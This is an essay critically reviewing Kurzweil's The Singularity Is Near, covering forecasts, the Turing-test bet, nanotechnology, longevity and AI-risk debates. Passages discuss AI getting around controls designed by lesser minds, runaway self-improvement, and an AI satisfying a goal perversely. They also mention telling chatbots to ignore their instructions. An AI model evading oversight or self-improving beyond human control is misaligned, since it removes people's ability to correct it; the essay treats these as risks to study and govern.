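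He also suggested why the gains might be modest. In weather forecasting, he wrote, each equal improvement requires an exponential increase in computation. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that ten times as much computation reduced a language model's prediction error by only about a tenth. Buyers have still paid for such improvements. The chipmaker Nvidia's annual revenue from data centres rose from about $15 billion to about $115 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years, which suggests an elasticity well above one for this kind of computing. Weather forecasters have since found a way around the obstacle. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learns from past weather, forecasts three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead.

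Quiggin (2026) republished the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. His scepticism about the economy holds up fairly well, since no rich country is growing at anything like the 70 percent a year he once imagined, but as a view of AI it is hard to reconcile with a year in which AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859. He could reasonably answer that mathematics is a special case. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Current systems are therefore superhuman at some very hard things and unreliable at ordinary professional work, a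 gap that seems unlikely to last twenty years.

### The Chinese Room

Most of the fourteen criticisms in chapter 9 concern what machines will be able to do. The philosopher John Searle instead asked whether a machine that could do everything would understand what it was doing. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program for answering questions in Chinese, and his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle says that neither the man nor anything else in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing the room lacks.

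Kurzweil replies to Searle that the man is only the processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes he would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil writes. He also thinks the image of a man shuffling slips of paper makes the system look too simple to understand anything. A program that could answer any question would have to be about as complex as a brain, and running it by hand would take millions of years. Kurzweil adds that Searle's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that brains don't understand, because neurotransmitters mean nothing by themselves.

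Searle answered the point about the whole system by supposing that the man memorises the program and does all the steps in his head. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Kurzweil would say that the memorised program understands even though the man doesn't, and at that point each side is mostly restating its intuition.

Kurzweil's claim that a "purely formal" program could never converse convincingly is weaker. He seems to mean a program of hand-written rules about symbols, but Searle meant anything a computer runs, including a neural network, whose operations are all arithmetic. Language models now answer unexpected questions in fluent Chinese, so something close to Searle's room exists, and philosophers still disagree about whether anything in it understands. Kurzweil concedes that we can learn nothing from the thought experiment about whether a machine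 would be conscious. Searle's argument doesn't affect Kurzweil's predicted dates, which depend on what machines can do.

### The 2029 forecast

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer must persuade at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

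The bet is still open. In 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by posing as a teenage boy. Kurzweil tried the chatbot, was unimpressed, and declined to claim he had won the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine actually passed.

The best evidence so far is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in 2025. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one was the person. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted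 young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. In a later experiment, another 205 people played fifteen-minute games.

| System | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
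| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | not tested |

If interrogators couldn't tell a system from a person, they would choose it as the human 50 percent of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. GPT-4.5 therefore passed the test as researchers usually run it, and the ELIZA scores show that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

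The study falls well short of Kapor's terms, which require two-hour conversations, eight times as long as those in the study's longer version. A committee that includes Kapor or his representative will also pick the judges. The study's interrogators mostly made small talk, and only about 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators who typed nonsense or told the system to ignore its instructions caught the machine more often, and a well-prepared judge would know to try this. Still, as of October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

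The experiment also weakens the case for Kurzweil's choice of test. He treats a pass as proof of strong AI because he thinks convincing conversation draws on all of human intelligence. GPT-4.5 passed the short version even though it was much weaker at most intellectual work than the models of late 2026, and it failed to fool most people without a persona. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems more than how intelligent it is.

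Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, are closer to what Kurzweil meant by strong AI. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to a November report on Digg. Both men work for a company that sells AI, and Legg's threshold is lower than Hassabis's. Still, 2029 struck most experts as absurd in 2005 and is now an ordinary forecast in the industry, even slightly late by Legg's estimate. Kurzweil kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He will probably be right or only a few years early, though the brain models he expected to lead to strong AI have contributed almost nothing.

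### Nanobots and ageing

Kurzweil's forecasts about the body have done much worse. He expected molecular nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and nanobots to be working inside people's brains in the 2030s. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, called the idea of nanobots in the bloodstream "silly". Kurzweil answers in chapter 9 that scientists underestimate later generations of technology because they are trained to be cautious about their current work. That may be true of scientists in general, but it doesn't show that nanobots can be built.

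Nobody has built a nanobot of the kind Kurzweil describes. Medicine does use nanoparticles, such as the fat droplets that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, but these are chemical packages with no computer or motor. Linden also argued that brain cells are packed so tightly that a robot the size of a blood cell would have to tear its way through them if it left the capillaries. The closest thing to Kurzweil's brain interface is an implant. Neuralink first placed one of its implants in a person in January 2024. It had about a thousand electrodes, and surgeons had to open the skull to insert it.

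Longevity matters to Kurzweil personally. His father died of a heart attack in his fifties, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in future technology to that loss. Exploring that technology has made him certain that his father will be back. In interviews around the time of the book, he said that in about fifteen years, or roughly 2020, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Researchers call this point "longevity escape velocity". *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Kurzweil, now 78, expects it around 2032. He doesn't claim that people will be immortal, since accidents and infections would still kill them.

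American life expectancy at birth rose by only about one year between 2005 and 2023, a period that includes the pandemic. Kurzweil now argues that AI will let researchers screen millions of molecules and simulate biology instead of running slow experiments. The screening is already happening, but Gefen found that most work against ageing itself is still in cells, animals or small preliminary human studies, and that much of it targets particular diseases. A treatment for ageing also needs trials long enough to show that people age more slowly, and faster computers do little to shorten those trials. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen from millions of dollars in 2005 to under $1,000, but life expectancy has not improved at anything like the same rate.

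### The 86 percent figure

Admirers often cite an accuracy rate of 86 percent for Kurzweil's predictions. The number comes from his own 2010 essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 127 as correct: 115 entirely, and 12 "essentially", meaning they came true within a year or two of the date. None of the predictions comes from *The Singularity Is Near*, and all of them looked only ten years ahead.

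*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) objected that Kurzweil's promise that scientists would reverse engineer the brain's "basic functions" was vague enough to let him declare victory at almost any time. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers, rather than Kurzweil himself, to score the 2009 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reported that they rated only about half as true or weakly true, which is still respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead about fast-moving technology. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the same book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them false.

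## What does the book say about danger, and what did writers on AI risk find missing?

In chapter 8, Kurzweil continues an argument with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The argument began in a hotel bar after a conference in the autumn of 1998, as Joy (2000) recalled in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Kurzweil was telling John Searle that people would turn into robots or merge with them, and he gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He took the idea seriously because of Kurzweil's record as an inventor, but he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the danger.

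### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy worried most about self-replication, because an engineered microbe or a nanobot could make copies of itself, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. That would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals.

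Joy considered defensive shields and rejected them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the biosphere, made of nanobots that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy replied that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, even though it meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The optimists didn't reassure him, since even Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

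Joy's model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons before the international convention of 1972. The example also shows how hard relinquishment is, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Joy knew that verification would be harder for technologies that companies develop for profit, and he expected inspections to cause conflicts over privacy and trade secrets.

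Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, accepted most of Joy's premises. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought these technologies impossible. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, results from miniaturisation in many industries, so nobody could stop it by closing one project. In his view, a ban on the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. It would also deny treatments to people with cancer.

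In chapter 8, Kurzweil argues that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop these technologies from advancing. Even that would probably fail, because secret work would continue while responsible scientists lost the tools to develop defences. He therefore favours what he calls fine-grained relinquishment, which means banning particular dangerous designs while allowing other research in the field, along with much more spending on defence.

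Kurzweil's case against halting technology in general is persuasive, but his case against halting one part of it is less so. Many democracies prohibit human reproductive cloning without becoming police states. But cloning people has little commercial or military value, so they give up almost nothing by prohibiting it. The technologies Joy feared have both kinds of value, so a ban on any of them would need much stronger enforcement.

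### Pathogens and nanobots

Kurzweil treated engineered pathogens as the most immediate danger. He thought an ordinary university laboratory would soon be able to make a virus deadlier than an atomic bomb. He proposed defending against new viruses by responding quickly, which meant sequencing the virus, designing a vaccine or a drug that silences its genes, and getting regulators to approve it.

Covid-19 tested this plan. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, by which time the official worldwide death toll had passed 1.6 million. Kurzweil was right about how fast scientists could design a vaccine. But testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and someone releasing an engineered virus could choose one that spreads faster or kills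 more often.

In October 2005, weeks after the book came out, Kurzweil and Joy agreed on one case. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and put its full genome in a public database. In "Recipe for Destruction", a *New York Times* article of 17 October, they called the publication extremely foolish. They argued that building the virus from its genome would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a design, since it takes no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that releasing it could kill far more people. They wanted scientists to publish the useful findings, such as which mutations made the virus so deadly, and share the full sequence only under security controls. They also called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

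The article is a good example of fine-grained relinquishment, because its proposal would have restricted one document without restricting the rest of virology. It came too late to work, as Kurzweil and Joy partly admitted, because nobody can take back a sequence once it is on the Internet. Such restrictions also slow defenders, who can work quickly when a sequence is published, as they did in January 2020. That argument for publication is stronger for a virus already spreading among people than for one that had been extinct for decades.

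Kurzweil's second danger is "gray goo", nanobots that copy themselves using the carbon in living things. He assumes that the biosphere contains 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a nanobot needs 10⁶ of them, so consuming all the carbon would take 10³⁹ nanobots. A single nanobot would need about 130 doublings to reach that number. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours.

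Kurzweil's figure for the carbon in living things is too high. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that they contain about 550 billion tonnes of it, or roughly 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. Because the nanobots multiply by doubling, the correction shortens the process by only about 25 minutes. Travel time matters more, since Kurzweil thinks nanobots so small would need weeks to spread around the world. He then describes a worse attack, in which they first spread thinly and unnoticed, using one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. Fifty more doublings, taking less than an hour and a half, would then consume the remaining biomass everywhere at once.

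To prevent accidents, Kurzweil recommends the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. A nanobot built this way doesn't carry the instructions for copying itself and must get them from a secure central server, so its operators can stop replication by switching off the signal. This wouldn't stop a terrorist, who would build nanobots that carry their own instructions. Kurzweil concedes that a determined enemy could get past such safeguards, so he also wants the nanobot immune system that Joy rejected. He replies to Joy's objection that people are better off with an immune system even though it sometimes attacks them.

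Kurzweil finds some reassurance in computer viruses, which copy themselves as gray goo would. In *Promise + Peril* he estimated that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He acknowledged that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. They probably would, but the defenders of computer networks have had thousands of outbreaks to learn from and could restore the machines after each one, and people would have no such chance to practice against gray goo.

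### Protection from strong AI

None of these defences would work against strong AI. A broadcast signal restrains a nanobot because the nanobot is not intelligent enough to get around it. Kurzweil writes that there is "no purely technical strategy that is workable" against strong AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one.

Kurzweil relies instead on the way AI will develop. He expects many groups to build it in small steps, with customers accepting or rejecting each one, so he thinks an open market gives AI the best chance of reflecting widely held values. He thinks secret government programmes would make dangerous uses more likely. He also expects AI to be inside our bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He recommends promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society today, and he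 admits that this is vague.

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) liked the book but found this answer inadequate. He was puzzled that the section on dangers described disasters from genetic engineering and nanobots but none from AI. He also asked who "us" would be. He argued that the first people to own or merge with powerful AI would be rich and powerful, and would keep their competitive instincts. Without regulation, he expected the intelligence gap among people to exceed the gap between people and their pets.

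Hibbard pointed out that Kurzweil's argument would also justify leaving nuclear weapons to the market, since people build and control those too. He cited the influenza article as evidence that Kurzweil did not trust openness when a technology was dangerous enough. That comparison is a little unfair, because Kurzweil and Joy had asked for controlled access to one genome, not a secret government programme. But Kurzweil still has to explain why he would restrict the design of a virus and leave what he considers a more powerful technology to the market.

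In chapter 9, Kurzweil answers worries about inequality by saying that new technologies are expensive while they work badly and become almost free once they work well. Mobile phones followed this pattern, and so has access to AI. But someone who pays a small subscription for an AI model has little control over what its developer trains it to value.

Kurzweil's timeline is a problem even if he is right about everything else. He expects strong AI by 2029, but he doesn't expect people's minds to be mostly machine until the 2030s. The first strong AI would therefore run in somebody's data centre and would not be "us" for some years.

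Hibbard also rejected the claim that no technical strategy could work. Clever machines will get around a barrier if they want to, so he proposed designing them without that desire. AI systems that complied with regulations could then help detect and eliminate those that didn't, much as Kurzweil's defensive nanobots would hunt dangerous ones. In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2006) suggested building AI that values human happiness more than its own freedom from serving people.

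Hibbard's reply exposes a gap in Kurzweil's argument, which treats the AI as an opponent from the start. But giving a machine the right motives is hard. Hibbard had earlier proposed training machines to recognise happiness from people's faces and voices, and Yudkowsky objected in a 2008 paper that a superintelligence might satisfy such a goal by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Kurzweil cites Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and repeats his warning that the first self-improving AI has to be right the first time, since nobody could recall it, but he doesn't build a plan on this work. In September 2005, a reviewer of Kurzweil's book on the Bayesian Investor Blog called his attitude to AI risk complacent, but also doubted that many researchers would understand Yudkowsky's guidelines.

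### Yudkowsky's criticisms

Yudkowsky's objections to Kurzweil predate the book. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a June 2002 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil wanted only to predict the Singularity and never to influence it. Saying that a project would make a good outcome more likely implies that the outcome could be bad without it. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil saw every such suggestion as weakening his case for inevitability, and so argued against it.

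This criticism is too harsh on the 2005 book. In Chapter 8, Kurzweil asks governments to spend more on defensive technology and to approve new medicines faster, which assumes that their choices affect the outcome. The criticism applies better to his treatment of strong AI, because he offers no research programme for it.

Yudkowsky's second complaint was that superhuman AI changed nothing in Kurzweil's forecasts. He had asked Kurzweil why machines that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that such machines were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was ordinary technological progress, which would produce superhuman minds and then carry on at the same pace.

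Kurzweil has a reasonable defence, since the law of accelerating returns already includes the help that computers give to the people who design them. He also discusses "runaway AI" in chapter 5, where he asks the reader to imagine a hundred people picked at random in a shopping mall and told to improve human intelligence. They would get nowhere, even if they thought faster and remembered more. He argues that a machine that has just passed the Turing test is in a similar position and will need time to master engineering. But he expects intelligence to grow very rapidly once machines can do the work of a hundred engineers, then a thousand and then a million.

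This explains why the explosion might not start on the day a machine passes the Turing test, but not why it should take until 2045. Kurzweil gets that date by extending the hardware trend, and he makes no allowance for the work of a million tireless engineers.

Yudkowsky wrote *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The essay separates three ideas that people were combining under the word "Singularity". Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger one.

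| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would | Nobody can predict what happens after they arrive | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create minds that are smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

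Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that nobody can describe the world after that point, and the other that progress would by then be running at the speed of transistors, far ahead of Moore's law.

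Kurzweil draws on all three schools. He avoids outright contradiction by adopting only the core claims of the second and third, but he needs the strong claim of the first to get his dates.

In Horgan's later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky said that Moore's law can't predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. The threshold that mattered to him was when AI could strongly improve itself, and nobody had a graph of progress towards that. He also thought merging humans with machines was an unlikely route to superhuman intelligence. Engineers, he argued, built fast cars long before anyone could have fitted a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and the car would still beat such a horse. He said outcomes could be good, but only after hard work that the people in charge might have little incentive to do.

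In the same interview, he said that whether there is an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps an AI find the next. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes an AI clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ, then k²δ, and so on. If k is below 1, the total approaches δ/(1 − k). With k = 0.9, the total is only ten times the first improvement, and progress slows toward a halt. With k = 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement alone is 117 times the first. We can't infer k for AI research from Kurzweil's curves, because people did almost all the research behind them. Yudkowsky argued that k is above 1 over a long range, partly because chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. But chess is an easy case, since a program can test a new idea by playing millions of games, while an AI researcher may have to train an expensive model.

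### A bend in OpenAI's curve

In November 2026, OpenAI released data relevant to how smooth the curves are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. If a model gives probability p to the word fragment that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −log p, so better predictions lower the average loss.

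In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

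The bend doesn't show that AI had begun to speed up its own development, so it doesn't settle the argument in Yudkowsky's favour. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used computing power it already had. gw faulted the METR analysis for leaving this possibility out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

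Broader measures of ability show no matching bend in 2026. METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that reasons at length before answering can improve greatly while its pretraining loss hardly changes. Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and he too stresses that loss leaves out the later stage of training.

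Kurzweil could fairly claim this pattern as support, since one method stalled, another took over, and overall progress continued, which is how he says paradigms replace one another. But overall progress hasn't been perfectly smooth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, while the fourth followed a straight line throughout. Yudkowsky, in a comment on OpenAI's graph quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, even a perfectly smooth curve wouldn't have shown when a model would be able to do a particular thing.

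OpenAI released the data to support a proposal that resembles fine-grained relinquishment. As Kaplan describes it, AI companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kurzweil had recommended such restrictions for nanobots but not for AI. Kaplan sees drawbacks to basing limits on loss, but he agrees that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are still uncertain about alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals.

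### The book's readers

Later writers on AI risk avoided relying on Kurzweil's curves. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, reviewed the case that human-level AI could arrive this century and that superhuman AI would follow. They said they did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware would determine progress in software, or that technological trends would be exponential, and they cited Kurzweil's book for the last assumption. They argued that AI could arrive by several routes, so their case didn't depend on any one trend. This made it harder to refute but much less specific about timing.

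Kurzweil still brought people to the subject. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2002 that some of Kurzweil's readers would search for "Singularity" and end up at the institute, though he considered this an accident. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who has long warned about the risks of AI, said in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that he formed his expectations about AI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil put other people off. In online discussions of the 2005 book, one reader recalled that Kurzweil's writings and public persona had kept him from taking the Singularity seriously for years. Another had come across the idea in a list of pseudosciences, seen the exponential graphs and dismissed it, although he already believed AI was achievable and would change the world.
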